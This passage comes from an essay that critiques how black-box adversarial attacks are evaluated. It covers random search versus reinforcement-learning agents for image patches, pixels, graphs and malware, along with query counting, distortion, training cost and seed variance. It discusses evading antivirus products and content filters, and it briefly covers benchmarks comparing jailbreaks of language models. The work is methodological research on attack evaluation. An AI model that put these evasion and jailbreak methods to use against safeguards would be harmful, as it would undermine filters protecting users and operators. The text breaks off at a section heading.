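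The two columns differ in more than texture. In the right-hand column, the squares have a fixed size, the attack adds them one at a time, and it can use up to ten instead of three. A run that added plain squares in the same way would show how much of the 75 points comes from the textures. Yang and colleagues built the dictionary by clustering features of ImageNet's training images, so the attack does depend on learning from data, but most of its success rate doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

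### What learning added to PatchAttack

The agents did need fewer queries than the sampler. They used 40% fewer in targeted attacks with textures and 68% fewer in untargeted attacks with up to four patches (1,137 compared with 3,523). The untargeted agents also left only 0.3% of images correctly classified, compared with 1.1% for the sampler.

These savings would matter to an attacker who pays for each query, but they are measured against a method that isn't designed to be fast. Metropolis-Hastings accepts some worse placements, and a search that kept only improvements might have needed fewer queries. The savings also depend on how long each method works on one patch before adding another, and the appendix doesn't give the sampler's rule for this.

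With plain rectangles, learning reduces the area that the attack covers. In untargeted attacks, both methods fooled the model on nearly every image, but the agent covered 5.4% of the picture and the sampler 16.9%. When the sampler was given textures, it also got down to 5.4%. In targeted attacks, the sampler's rectangles covered more than two thirds of the image, which is hardly a patch.

The agent may be much better at finding small effective rectangles, or the two methods may have been optimising different objectives. The agent's reward penalises area, but Yang and colleagues don't report whether the sampler had the same penalty. If the sampler used the very weak penalty printed in Fawzi and Frossard's paper, it would have barely favoured smaller rectangles. Running both methods with the same area penalty would settle the question.

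### Why random search does well with good options

A small calculation in *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) shows how the search space can substitute for a learned policy. Sparse-RS is a framework for attacks that change only a small part of the input. Several of the same researchers had earlier designed Square Attack.

Suppose an input has $d$ on-or-off features and the attacker may change $k$ of them. The victim model is linear, so each change shifts its score by a fixed amount whatever else the attacker changes. Changing any $k$ of the $m$ most damaging features is enough. Random search starts with $k$ features, swaps one of them for another at random, queries the victim model and keeps the swap if the score has improved. If $i$ of the current features are already among the best $m$, the chance that the next swap adds another is

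$$\frac{k-i}{k}\cdot\frac{m-i}{d-k}.$$

The first factor is the chance of dropping a feature that isn't good enough, and the second is the chance of picking one that is. If the search starts with none of the best $m$, the expected number of queries is the sum of the inverses of these chances:

$$\text{expected queries} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{k}{k-i}\cdot\frac{d-k}{m-i}.$$

Suppose an attacker may change ten of 10,000 features. Random search needs about 155,000 queries on average if the attack works only with the ten best features, but about 295 if it works with any ten of the best thousand.

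In the second case, about one feature in ten is good enough. A learned policy that proposed good features five times as often would cut the 295 queries to 59. A researcher who knew enough to delete 8,000 of the 9,000 useless features in advance would get the same reduction without learning. Both make a good proposal more likely, so an attack that has already benefited from one has less to gain from the other. This is roughly what happened in PatchAttack, where the dictionary had removed most of the useless patterns before the agent made its first choice.

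The formula assumes that features don't interact. Croce and colleagues expect this assumption to hold approximately close to the original input, since most modern neural networks are linear in small regions. It is less likely to hold for patches, because the right pattern depends on where the patch is placed.

### Random search with control of every pixel

Croce and colleagues also built Patch-RS, a random search for patches, and compared it directly with PatchAttack. Like Square Attack, Patch-RS learns nothing from one image to the next.

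1. Fill the patch with 1,000 overlapping squares of random size and colour, and place it on the image.
2. Recolour a random square inside the patch and query the victim model. Keep the change if the true class's lead has shrunk. Do this four times.
3. Move the patch by a random distance, at first up to three quarters of the image's width, and keep the move if it helps.
4. Return to step 2, with smaller squares and shorter moves as the queries run out. Near the end, change one colour channel of one pixel at a time.

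Untargeted attacks use this schedule. Targeted attacks try a new position only once every ten steps, because they have a larger patch to fill and more queries available.

The comparison used 500 ImageNet images with one patch per image. Untargeted attacks used a 20 × 20 pixel patch and 10,000 queries, while targeted attacks used a 40 × 40 pixel patch and 50,000 queries. The table includes two other random searches from the same framework, which move the patch in the same way but fill it using existing attacks. One of them uses SignHunter, a hand-designed attack that flips the signs of changes. LOAP is a gradient attack that adjusts the pixels and shifts the patch a few pixels at a time. Croce and colleagues ran it both with white-box access and with gradients estimated from queries.

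| Attack | Untargeted, VGG | Untargeted, ResNet | Targeted, VGG | Targeted, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack, textured | 46.1% | 49.0% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| LOAP, estimated gradients | 55.1% | 40.6% | 23.9% | 18.4% |
| Random search with SignHunter | 82.6% | 75.3% | 63.6% | 48.6% |
| Random search with Square Attack | 85.6% | 78.5% | 70.9% | 53.7% |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 79.5% | 72.7% | 55.6% |
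| LOAP, white-box | 98.3% | 82.2% | 99.4% | 94.8% |

Patch-RS beats PatchAttack by 42 points in untargeted attacks on VGG and by 31 on ResNet. VGG should, if anything, have favoured PatchAttack, because Yang and colleagues made its textures with a network from the same family.

Defenders of PatchAttack can reasonably reply that it wasn't designed for these conditions. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels covers 0.8% of the image. In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, the smallest patches covered 2%, and the attack could add more when one wasn't enough. Their targeted attacks with 2% patches covered 7.8% of the image on average, or about four patches. Removing the option to add patches probably explains much of the fall in targeted success from 97.6% to about 5%. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that PatchAttack mostly relied on several patches, and they took care to ask its designers for the best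 settings for untargeted attacks.

The two attacks also had very different search spaces. Patch-RS can give each of the 400 pixels any of eight colours, which allows about $10^{361}$ patterns in each position. PatchAttack can only cut its patch from 30 prepared textures. Even if each texture image were as large as the photograph, there would be fewer than $10^{11}$ combinations of texture, cut and position. The textures may not contain a good pattern for a tiny patch, in which case no agent could find one.

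However, more freedom doesn't guarantee a better attack. LOAP with estimated gradients can also set every pixel, yet it did worse than PatchAttack on ResNet in the untargeted test. Each of its steps takes 11 queries, so a budget of 10,000 allows only about 900 steps, and each step moves the patch by no more than five pixels. The search method therefore matters as well as the search space. But the three random searches, none of which involves learning, are within about five points of one another in the untargeted tests.

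A random search over the texture dictionary, with one 20 × 20 patch, would isolate the agent's contribution. If this search also succeeded on about half the images, PatchAttack's low score would be due to the dictionary and the patch limit. That seems likely, given the four-way comparison at larger sizes. Testing an agent that recoloured squares inside the patch would show whether learning could improve on Patch-RS.

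### Tuning and resolution in RIBA

An attack's settings also limit what it can find, and researchers usually tune their own attack more carefully than its competitors. For example, Krone and colleagues chose the settings for RIBA, which trains a small actor and critic for each image, on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18 they used for the main comparison. They ran each baseline with the settings its designers suggest.

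On that model, RIBA needed 107 queries on average and Square Attack needed 147. That gap of 40 queries is much smaller than the effect of RIBA's own settings. With the usual target for the actor's randomness, RIBA needed 306 queries in a test on 200 images, about twice as many as Square Attack needed on the full test set. RIBA's lead therefore depended on the target that Krone and colleagues chose. On ImageNet, where they kept almost all of these settings, RIBA no longer had an advantage in mean queries.

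Square Attack might have benefited from tuning too. Its main setting is the share of the image that the first squares cover, usually 5%. When Croce and colleagues adapted Square Attack to patches, they tuned this setting to 40% of the patch for untargeted attacks and 20% for targeted ones. Attacking with patches is a different task, but these values suggest that the best setting depends on the problem. A fair comparison would tune both attacks with the same effort, on images and models that don't appear in the final test.

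Krone and colleagues also gave RIBA a smaller search space on ImageNet. RIBA computes its perturbation at 32 × 32 pixels, then enlarges it to the image's size. For ViT-B/16, this means choosing 3,072 values instead of 150,528. For Inception-v3, which takes larger images, they found that RIBA worked better if they repeated the pattern to fill a 64 × 64 grid before enlarging it. They did not adjust any other setting for a particular model or image size.

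They describe the low resolution as a way to save computation, but it probably makes the attack stronger as well. An enlarged perturbation consists of coarse blotches, and coarse changes work well against convolutional networks. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests, squares of one colour needed less than a fifth as many queries as scattered pixels. (It could also hurt on images where only fine detail would fool the model.)

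The results for SimBA, a simpler random search in the same comparison, fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, where RIBA works at full resolution, SimBA needed 2.2 times as many queries as RIBA. On ImageNet, where only RIBA used the coarse grid, SimBA needed 3.7 times as many against ViT-B/16 and 6.6 times as many against Inception-v3. The larger images may have been harder for SimBA for other reasons. Restricting SimBA to the same coarse patterns would test whether the grid explains the wider gap.

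### What the baseline is allowed to know

In attacks on graphs, a learned policy and its baselines often differ in the information they have about the victim model. G²A2C, which adds fake nodes near a target, queries the victim and learns from the probabilities the victim returns. Ju and colleagues present it as the first black-box node injection attack that doesn't need a surrogate model's gradients. TDGIA, the strongest hand-designed baseline, gets its gradients from a surrogate and doesn't use the victim's outputs.

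Comparing the complete attacks is reasonable for someone deciding which attack to worry about. But the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning was the right way to use the extra information, because a simple rule with access to the same answers might have done as well.

Chen and colleagues' work on single fake nodes suggests that such a rule could come close, because a greedy rule using the victim's gradient nearly matched their learned policy. But the greedy rule had white-box access, so this comparison favors the greedy rule rather than the learned policy.

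A better baseline would be a random search that sends queries to the victim. It would give the fake node a random set of words, swap one word at a time and keep each swap that raised the victim's loss. Croce and colleagues used this kind of search on a very similar problem, attacking a detector of malicious Android apps. They added up to 80 or 160 on-or-off features to each app, out of 233,727 available. With up to 10,000 queries, the random search reached a high success rate and beat two attacks that estimated gradients, especially when queries were few.

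An attack with less information can be the stronger baseline. In another of their tests, the attacker could change 50 pixels of an ImageNet picture by any amount. Random search raised a VGG network's error rate to 98.2%, while a gradient attack with full access to the network reached 87.0%. Choosing which pixels to change is a discrete problem, which small gradient steps handle poorly. The same could be true of choosing which words or graph edges to change. If a learned policy beats a gradient attack on a graph, the reason may therefore be a weakness of gradient attacks that random search would also avoid.

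### Hand-written rules inside the policy

Learned policies also contain hand-written rules. In G²A2C, the formula for choosing an edge adds a bonus for the target's neighbours to the network's scores. Ju and colleagues also limit the networks' input to the part of the graph near the target, because most victim models can't use information from further away. Both decisions are sound, but methods that rely on this kind of knowledge are usually called heuristics.

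A control that keeps these rules and removes only the learned part would measure what learning adds. For five of the attacks, it could look like this.

| Attack | Rule written by hand | Control without learning |
|---|---|---|
| RL Max Loss | Discards any change that doesn't help at once | Propose random changes and keep the rule |
| RLAB | Ranks patches of the image by their effect | Keep the rankings and choose the number of patches at random |
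| G²A2C | Favours the target's neighbours | Set the edge network's weights to zero, leaving only the bonus |
| TIRBA | Always links to the target and hints at the second most likely class | Keep the link and the hint, and drop the network's own scores |
| PatchHunter | Limits patterns to nine visual attributes | Draw 800 patterns at random and keep the best |

For G²A2C, the fake node's features need their own control, such as words copied from a random real node. Replacing the features and the edges separately would show which of the two networks had learned something useful.

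### The untrained agent as a control

The most general of these controls is the same agent before training. It has the same available alterations, acceptance rule and step limit as the trained agent, so whatever it achieves can't be due to learning. Researchers who train a policy on many inputs already have this agent and only need to test it on the same held-out inputs as the trained one.

An untrained network may not be a fair stand-in for random search, because its starting weights can make it favour a few actions or propose only tiny changes. It is safer to run a uniformly random agent too, and to tune the size of the changes it proposes.

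Per-input attacks need a slightly different control, because they train and attack at the same time. With the settings that Croce and colleagues got from PatchAttack's designers, the agent apparently learns in 25 rounds of 400 queries. The first 400 placements come from an agent that hasn't learned anything about the image, so the share of images on which they fool the classifier would be a useful baseline without extra queries. In RIBA, the control would be to draw perturbations without updating the actor. Krone and colleagues varied the number of updates per query between 20 and 160 but didn't try zero.

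Malware studies include random agents more often, with mixed results. Song and colleagues found that training made almost no difference to Gym-Malware. Kozák and colleagues found that training helped their PPO agent against the decision-tree detector it had trained on, but choosing at random from the same ten changes achieved more than two thirds of the trained agent's success rate.

Against antivirus products, the order was reversed. The trained agent's files got past them 2.3% of the time on average, and the random agent's 11.7%. Kozák and Jureček (2023) found the same pattern in *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate*. They altered 2,000 malware files with both agents and submitted them to leading antivirus products. For all nine products in their results, the random agent's evasion rate was between 1.9 and 8.7 times the trained agent's. Against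 the weakest product, the random agent reached 34.5% and the trained agent 4.0%.

Both agents altered each file until it fooled the decision-tree detector or had received 50 changes. The researchers then submitted the file to the antivirus products. The trained agent had learned to fool only the decision-tree detector, so its results against the antivirus products don't show that training made it worse at its task.

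The stopping rule may also have helped the random agent. That agent failed more often against the decision-tree detector, so more of its files went through all 50 changes. A heavily altered file is probably less likely to match anything in an antivirus product's database. If so, a better comparison would give every file the same number of changes.

Some of the altered files may also no longer work. Kozák and colleagues tested each of the ten changes on 100 harmless programs, and adding a new import left only 66 of them behaving as before. An agent that makes 50 random choices from the ten changes will almost certainly add an import at least once. Kozák and Jureček didn't check whether their finished files still ran. A broken program that gets past an antivirus product is no use to an attacker, so the random agent's lead could shrink if broken files were excluded.

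Kozák and Jureček also ran a second attack on the files where the first had failed. Using the same attack twice helped very little. When MAB-Malware, a bandit that reuses changes that worked before, followed the random agent, the average success rate against the antivirus products rose from 11.7% to 15.9%. Since repeating the same attack added so little, most of this gain probably came from MAB-Malware's new kinds of changes rather than from the extra attempt. But MAB-Malware also learns, so ruling out a contribution from the bandit would require testing random choices from the same list of changes.

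### The missing attacks on pixels

For attacks on individual pixels, the four-way comparison is still incomplete. Domico and colleagues compared a trained agent that changes five values at a time with Square Attack, which changes whole squares at random. The two methods differ in both learning and search space, so this comparison can't separate their effects. An untrained version of the agent would supply a missing case, random changes to five values at a time.

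The other missing attack is an agent that chooses squares. It would choose only six numbers per step: two for the square's position, one for its size and three for the direction of change, one per colour channel. Its proposals could initially follow the same distribution as Square Attack's, which would make Square Attack its untrained control. All four attacks would need the same perturbation budget, rule for accepting changes and tuning effort.

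If training improved the choice of five values but not the choice of squares, the agent would mostly be making up for a poor search space, and an attacker would do better with Square Attack. If training improved both, the best attack would be an agent that chooses squares, and the comparison would also show how much of that agent's advantage over Square Attack was learned.

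## How should queries, failures and distortion be counted?

A comparison between an agent and its untrained control can still mislead if the results table counts the wrong things. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) lists success rate, number of queries and perturbation size as the criteria for judging a black-box attack. An attack can usually improve on one of these by doing worse on another, so a better result on one means little unless the attacks being compared are about equal on the other two. Pretraining an attack policy also uses resources that a table of queries per image leaves out.

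### Averages that leave out the failures

Many papers report the mean number of queries over successful attacks only. Andriushchenko and colleagues do this for Square Attack, Domico and colleagues for their agents, and Krone and colleagues for RIBA. These means are hard to compare because each attack's mean covers a different set of images.

Suppose a test set has 50 easy images and 50 hard ones, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A fools the victim model on every easy image with 100 queries each and fails on every hard one. Attack B uses 80 queries on each easy image and also succeeds on 40 of the hard ones, with 2,000 queries each. Averaged over successes only, A uses 100 queries and B uses 933. B's average is about nine times as high because it includes hard images on which A fails, even though B uses fewer queries on every image that A can solve. If each failure counts as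 10,000 queries, the averages become 5,050 for A and 1,840 for B.

In their patch experiments, Croce and colleagues average query counts over all 500 images, which they say makes the counts comparable between attacks with different success rates. This choice affects how the attacks rank. If an attack uses all 10,000 queries whenever it fails, its mean over successes can be calculated from its success rate and its mean over all images. The table gives both means for untargeted attacks on VGG, with the last column calculated from the other two.

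| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, all images | Mean queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP, estimated gradients | 55.1% | 5,879 | about 2,520 |
| Random search with SignHunter | 82.6% | 2,479 | about 890 |
| Random search with Square Attack | 85.6% | 2,367 | about 1,080 |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 2,160 | about 1,070 |

Patch-RS is the most efficient of the four when all images are counted. Counting only successes would put random search with SignHunter first, even though it fails on more images.

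Averaging queries over all images doesn't make a comparison fair if an attack can stop before the query limit. PatchAttack has an early stopping rule, as Croce and colleagues note in their table. In targeted attacks on ResNet, it averaged 31,690 queries over all images, slightly fewer than the 32,290 for random search with Square Attack, but it succeeded on 6.0% of the images, compared with 53.7% for the random search. Counting every failure at the full limit removes the advantage of stopping early. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does this in its supplement. Counted this way, its attack, SWITCH, needs fewer queries than a version without the switching step because it succeeds more often.

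Another remedy is to compare attacks only on images that all of them solve. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) does something similar with a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial examples. The new method needed 33% fewer queries than Bandits when each attack was averaged over its own successes, and 53% fewer on the images that the weakest baseline had solved. Its success rate was also about 10% higher than that of Bandits, and the additional successes were presumably on difficult images, which raised its average query count. Andriushchenko and colleagues also recompute some of their averages on images that all three attacks solved. The comparison is then fair for those images, but it leaves out the harder ones, where a better attack may have its largest advantage.

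The same problem affects the agents of Domico and colleagues. Against ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, RL Min Norm averaged 148 queries per success and Square Attack 344, so the agent seems more than twice as efficient. But it succeeded on 17% of images and Square Attack on 31%. If both attacks have the same limit $N$, the means over all images are

$$0.17 \times 148 + 0.83N \quad\text{and}\quad 0.31 \times 344 + 0.69N,$$

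and Square Attack needs fewer queries whenever $N$ is above 582. HopSkipJump averaged 904 queries in its successful attacks on the same model, so any limit common to all the attacks must have been higher than that.

### Plotting success against the budget

Counting failures at the limit makes the average depend on the limit. In the example with attacks A and B, a limit of 1,000 queries would give averages of 550 and 540, almost a tie, because B would no longer solve any hard images within the limit. Averages at different limits can both be correct, but a reader with a different budget can't convert one into the other.

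A curve solves this. Let $S(q)$ be the share of attacked images on which the attack has succeeded after at most $q$ queries. Both kinds of average can be read from it:

$$\text{mean, failures counted as } N = \sum_{q=0}^{N-1}\big(1-S(q)\big), \qquad \text{mean over successes} = \frac{1}{S(N)}\sum_{q=0}^{N-1}\big(S(N)-S(q)\big).$$

The first measure is the area between the curve and 100%. The second is the area between the curve and its own final height, divided by that height. An attack that quickly reaches 20% and never improves does very well on the second measure, because it is compared only with its own final height.

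If one attack's curve of success rate against number of queries lies above another's everywhere, the first attack is better at any query limit. If the curves cross, the better attack depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Croce and colleagues plot such curves for attacks that change a limited number of pixels, and Andriushchenko and colleagues separately plot the first 200 queries, where the curves rise fastest. A single average can hide much of this variation. When Croce and colleagues' random search could change 150 pixels of an image, it fooled VGG on every image with a mean of 171 queries but a median of 25.

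If an attack succeeds on less than half the images and uses its full query budget on the rest, its median query count over all images equals the limit. LOAP with estimated gradients has a median at the 10,000-query limit against ResNet, which shows only that its success rate was below 50%.

The curves need careful reading at small query budgets. Croce and colleagues rescale the schedule of their random search to the maximum number of queries, so a search allowed 10,000 queries makes large changes for longer than one allowed 500. The longer search's curve at 500 queries therefore probably understates what the attack could do with a limit of 500 from the start, and a fair test at a small budget needs a separate run.

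Giving up early makes sense for some attackers. A spammer with thousands of pictures may not care which of them get past a filter. The relevant measure is then the total number of queries divided by the number of successes. In the example, B uses 184,000 queries for 90 successes, or about 2,040 each. If it gave up on every image after 80 queries, it would use 8,000 queries for 50 successes, or 160 each. PatchAttack stops early but still does worse than Patch-RS by this measure, at least with a single small patch. Its targeted attacks on VGG used about 587,000 queries per success, compared with 32,000 for Patch-RS.

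### Larger perturbations in the best result

Domico and colleagues' attack has its largest lead over Square Attack when attacking VGG-16 on SVHN. The table also gives the mean Euclidean length of the perturbations in successful attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL Min Norm | 65% | 186 | 0.42 |
| RL Max Loss | 60% | 255 | 0.30 |
| Square Attack | 48% | 273 | 0.30 |

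RL Min Norm leads Square Attack by 17 points in success rate and uses 32% fewer queries, but its perturbations are 40% longer on average. RL Max Loss, which has the same average distortion as Square Attack, leads it by 12 points and uses 7% fewer queries. So at equal average distortion, most of the lead in success rate remains, but most of the reduction in queries disappears.

Researchers could make the comparison with RL Min Norm fairer by counting its attacks as successful only when the perturbation's norm is at most 0.30, or by rerunning Square Attack with a limit of 0.42. Applying the 0.30 limit to RL Min Norm is somewhat unfair, because the agent would have learned to use less distortion if it had trained with a higher penalty on distortion. Rerunning Square Attack is easier to defend, because its limit is a setting and it needs no training.

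Two attacks with the same average distortion can also have different distortion limits. In an earlier version of the paper, with smaller changes per step and a different ResNet-50 as the victim, Domico and colleagues gave RL Max Loss a limit of 0.50 and ran Square Attack with limits of 0.40 and 0.45. Square Attack always uses nearly all the distortion it is allowed, so its average was 0.425, halfway between its two limits. RL Max Loss averaged only 0.37. It therefore used less distortion on average, but it could go up to 0.50 on a difficult image, while Square Attack could use at most 0.45.

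In that version, the two agents together succeeded on 82.2% of images near the end of training, at an average distortion of 0.411, and Square Attack succeeded on 69.1%. The distortion is less well matched than the combined average suggests, because that average describes neither agent and RL Min Norm had reached about 0.48 by then.

As with queries, the remedy is to plot a curve, this time with the perturbation budget on the horizontal axis. The earlier version has one for RL Max Loss, with limits from 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The trained agent beat an untrained one by an average of 13.2% across these limits. An untrained agent is the right control, so this is good evidence that training helped at more than one budget. The plot doesn't include Square Attack, so it can't show at which budgets the agent beats that heuristic.

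Researchers who evaluate defences have reached a similar conclusion. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that tests at one fixed budget are brittle and compares attacks across the whole curve of budgets. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses AttackBench, a benchmark for gradient-based attacks, which fixes the number of queries and measures how close each attack comes to the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. It counts forward and backward passes through the network as queries, so the count includes the computation of gradients. In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and colleagues developed their framework for comparing attack papers because success rates obtained under different constraints can't be used to rank attacks.

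Plotting success against queries at several perturbation budgets combines the two kinds of curve. The budget would be an area for patch attacks and a number of nodes and edges for node injection.

### How many attacks pay for the training?

For a pretrained policy, let $Q_{\text{train}}$ be the number of training queries, $q_h$ the mean number of queries per attack for the heuristic, and $q_\pi$ the mean for the trained policy. After $n$ attacks, the heuristic has used $nq_h$ queries and the policy $Q_{\text{train}} + nq_\pi$. The two totals are equal at

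$$n^* = \frac{Q_{\text{train}}}{q_h - q_\pi}.$$

If the policy doesn't save any queries per attack, it never makes up for the queries used to train it, though it may still be worth training for a higher success rate.

Domico and colleagues trained each agent for 1,200 updates. Each step uses one query, but their published settings don't include the number of steps between updates. If we assume 2,048, the default in the software they used for the earlier version, training an agent takes $1{,}200 \times 2{,}048 = 2{,}457{,}600$ queries. That earlier version lists a horizon of 4,096 steps and 32 parallel copies of the environment. If 4,096 is the total for all copies, the number of queries doubles. If each copy takes 4,096 steps, as the software normally counts them, one update takes 131,072 queries.

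The next table gives the break-even point for RL Max Loss against VGG-16 under all three assumptions. The agent saved 18 queries per successful attack on SVHN (273 minus 255) and 91 on CIFAR-10 (350 minus 259).

| Assumed queries per update | Training queries | Break-even at 18 saved | Break-even at 91 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2.5 million | 136,500 attacks | 27,000 attacks |
| 4,096 | 4.9 million | 273,100 attacks | 54,000 attacks |
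| 131,072 | 157 million | 8.7 million attacks | 1.7 million attacks |

In the earlier version, each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and its successful attacks took around 1,000 queries each, so training must have used something like five million queries.

These savings are averaged over successful attacks only, which understates the agent's advantage here. The agent succeeded on 60% of the SVHN images and Square Attack on 48%, so the agent also spent fewer queries on failures. If both attacks gave up after 1,000 queries, the means over all images would be 553 for the agent and 651 for Square Attack. The saving would then be 98 queries instead of 18, and the break-even point at 2,048 steps per update would fall from 136,500 attacks to about 25,000. A higher limit would lower it further. Readers can't calculate the true break-even point without the actual query limit and the number of steps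 per update, which a paper could report in one line.

For ResNet-50 on SVHN there is no break-even point. Square Attack succeeded more often than RL Max Loss and needed fewer queries per success.

### The case for paying anyway

Domico and colleagues answer the objection about the resources needed for training by saying that an attacker can train slowly or on a surrogate model, and that the agent's advantage grows over a long campaign.

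Querying slowly makes each query less suspicious, but it doesn't reduce their number. Sending 2,457,600 queries takes 28 days at one per second and almost five years at one per minute, by which time the owner would probably have replaced the model. Money matters less than time. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* quotes a 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 image queries for Google's service. At that price, training would cost about $3,700, and saving 18 queries would be worth less than three cents.

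Training on a surrogate is the stronger reply, because it could eliminate training queries to the victim. But Domico and colleagues measured their per-attack savings with agents trained against the victim itself, and an agent trained on a surrogate may save fewer queries or none.

The reply about long campaigns is stronger than the formula suggests, because an agent can attack while it trains. Some training episodes produce adversarial examples that the attacker can use, so the only part of $Q_{\text{train}}$ that should count as extra is the queries beyond those the heuristic would have used on the same images. The earlier version reports results for 5,000 images attacked in a row. Between the agents' first 100 attacks and their last 100, their success rate rose from 65.6% to 82.2% and their median number of queries fell from 1,279 to 831. Square Attack had a success rate of 69.1% and a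 median of 784 queries throughout.

After 5,000 attacks, the agents succeeded clearly more often but still used slightly more queries per adversarial example. An attacker who mainly wants a higher success rate might accept that. By this measure, the agents had not yet saved any queries, though counting the failures would again narrow the gap.

### Work done before the attack

Some attacks need few queries because their designers did much of the work offline. PatchAttack's texture dictionary takes 30,000 separate image optimisations to prepare, but no queries to the victim model. The same textures can be reused for every image and every ImageNet classifier, so the computation spent preparing them soon becomes negligible per attack, unlike the computation spent training a policy that the attacker has to retrain for each victim.

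Wei and colleagues' attack uses other face-recognition models as surrogates, and an attacker who can download those needs almost no queries to obtain them. Building a surrogate from the victim's answers can take many more. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) allows 150,000 queries for an attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that has no access to the victim's training data. The whole attack takes about 45 minutes on one graphics processor. If an attacker used 150,000 queries to build a surrogate, and a policy trained on it still saved 18 queries per attack, the attacker would break even after about 8,300 attacks. That is far fewer than 136,500, but it assumes that the policy works as well on the real victim as on the surrogate.

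Tuning uses queries as well. Domico and colleagues trained extra agents to choose the size of an action, and an attacker who ran that search against the victim would use queries on every trial run. Hand-designed attacks also need tuning. Square Attack's designers had to test different shapes and schedules, but they could do so on their own models, and everyone since has used the resulting rule without repeating the tests. For a fair account, a paper could list the queries to the victim, the queries to other models and the data each attack needs. Adding these together would hide the difference between an attacker with a good graphics processor and one with many accounts.

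### Queries that raise an alarm

So far every query to the victim has counted the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is unrealistic for security systems. If a classifier flags a query as banned content, the service may slow down or suspend the account that sent it, which doesn't happen when a query passes as harmless. They found that existing decision-based attacks make many flagged queries, and they designed versions that make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer. Some of the new versions need only moderately more queries in total, but others need far more.

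If an attack makes $q_0$ ordinary queries and $q_1$ flagged ones, and a flagged query costs $c$ times as much as an ordinary one, the total cost is

$$C = q_0 + c\,q_1.$$

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that most decision-based attacks implicitly set $c = 1$, while the stealthy attacks treat $c$ as infinite. Treating $c$ as infinite also leads to strange results, with millions of ordinary queries for every hundred flagged ones. The paper develops attacks for values in between.

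The best attack can depend on $c$, the number of ordinary queries that each flagged query counts as. About half the queries of existing decision-based attacks get flagged, so one that makes 500 queries has a weighted total of $250 + 250c$. Suppose a stealthier attack makes 2,000 ordinary queries and 50 flagged ones, for a total of $2{,}000 + 50c$. The first attack has the lower total only if $c$ is less than 8.75.

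Score-based attacks such as Square Attack and RL Max Loss do worse than decision-based attacks when only flagged queries are counted. Decision-based attacks often search along the boundary between two classes, so many of their queries are classified as harmless. Square Attack starts from the original image and stops at its first success. If the attacker wants to get a banned picture past a two-class filter, the filter flags every query except the last. Square Attack's average of 273 queries would then include 272 flagged ones, and RL Max Loss's average of 255 would include 254.

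Training makes this much worse for a pretrained policy. If the attacker trained on banned pictures, nearly all of the millions of training queries would also be flagged, because each episode could include at most one that passed. Sending the queries more slowly would not help much against a service that suspends accounts after a fixed number of violations. The attacker therefore almost has to train on a surrogate, unless a policy trained on harmless pictures also works on banned ones.

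*Fair ASR* (2026) proposes comparing jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a language model to produce what its developer has trained it to refuse, on a common budget of calls to the victim model. Every black-box attack has to make these calls, access to the victim is limited in practice, and anyone can count the calls. Some attacks also use another language model to write or revise their prompts, and *Fair ASR* reports those calls separately. This rule is sensible for attacks that start from scratch. For an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the budget would also have to include, or at least list, calls made to the victim during training.

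Even calls to the same model can differ greatly in price, because services usually charge by the token. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reruns published jailbreaks with the settings from their original papers and plots success against the mean number of tokens per query. The attacks PAIR and GTA have high success rates but use many more tokens than ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR, which have competitive success rates. Ranking attacks only by success rate or only by number of calls would not show this difference.

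## How far does one result carry over to other runs, models and defences?

Even if a researcher counts every query correctly, the result covers only one trained agent attacking one model. Repeating the training with a different random seed gives a different agent, because the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines the agent's initial weights, the order of the training images and the actions the agent tries first.

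### The luck of a training run

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were so far apart that a reader could have mistaken them for results from two different algorithms. Reinforcement learning is prone to this because the agent's actions produce its training data, so an unlucky start can affect all the data it collects afterwards.

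Square Attack is random too, but it draws new random numbers for every image, so the effects of chance mostly average out over thousands of images. A pretrained policy comes from a single training run, so chance in that run affects its results on every image it attacks.

The patch experiments of Croce and colleagues suggest that the reuse matters more than the learning. In targeted attacks on a VGG network, they ran a random search that made a new patch for each image, and its success rate varied by about 1.2 points between seeds. The same kind of search then made universal patches, where one patch has to work on every image. Its success rate now varied by 3.6 points, even though each figure was an average over ten target classes. For Patch-RS the spread rose less, from 0.9 to 1.3 points. PatchAttack does use reinforcement learning, but it trains a new agent for every image, and its spread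 was also only about 1.2 points. (The universal patches were larger and had only three seeds, so the comparison is rough.)

For a pretrained policy, the training run is therefore the unit to resample. Suppose a researcher trains $R$ agents and tests them all on the same $N$ images. The variance of their average success rate is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar S) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{N},$$

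where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread between agents and $\sigma_{\text{image}}$ the spread between images. Domico and colleagues tested on 5,000 unseen CIFAR-10 images. At a success rate of 59%, the choice of images alone gives a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points. That interval applies to the same agent on other images and leaves out the variation between agents.

If three agents differ by 3 points, the standard error is about 1.9 points. Doubling the number of images would lower it only to 1.8, while doubling the number of runs would lower it to 1.4. Treating three runs on 5,000 images as 15,000 independent results would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

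### What three runs can support

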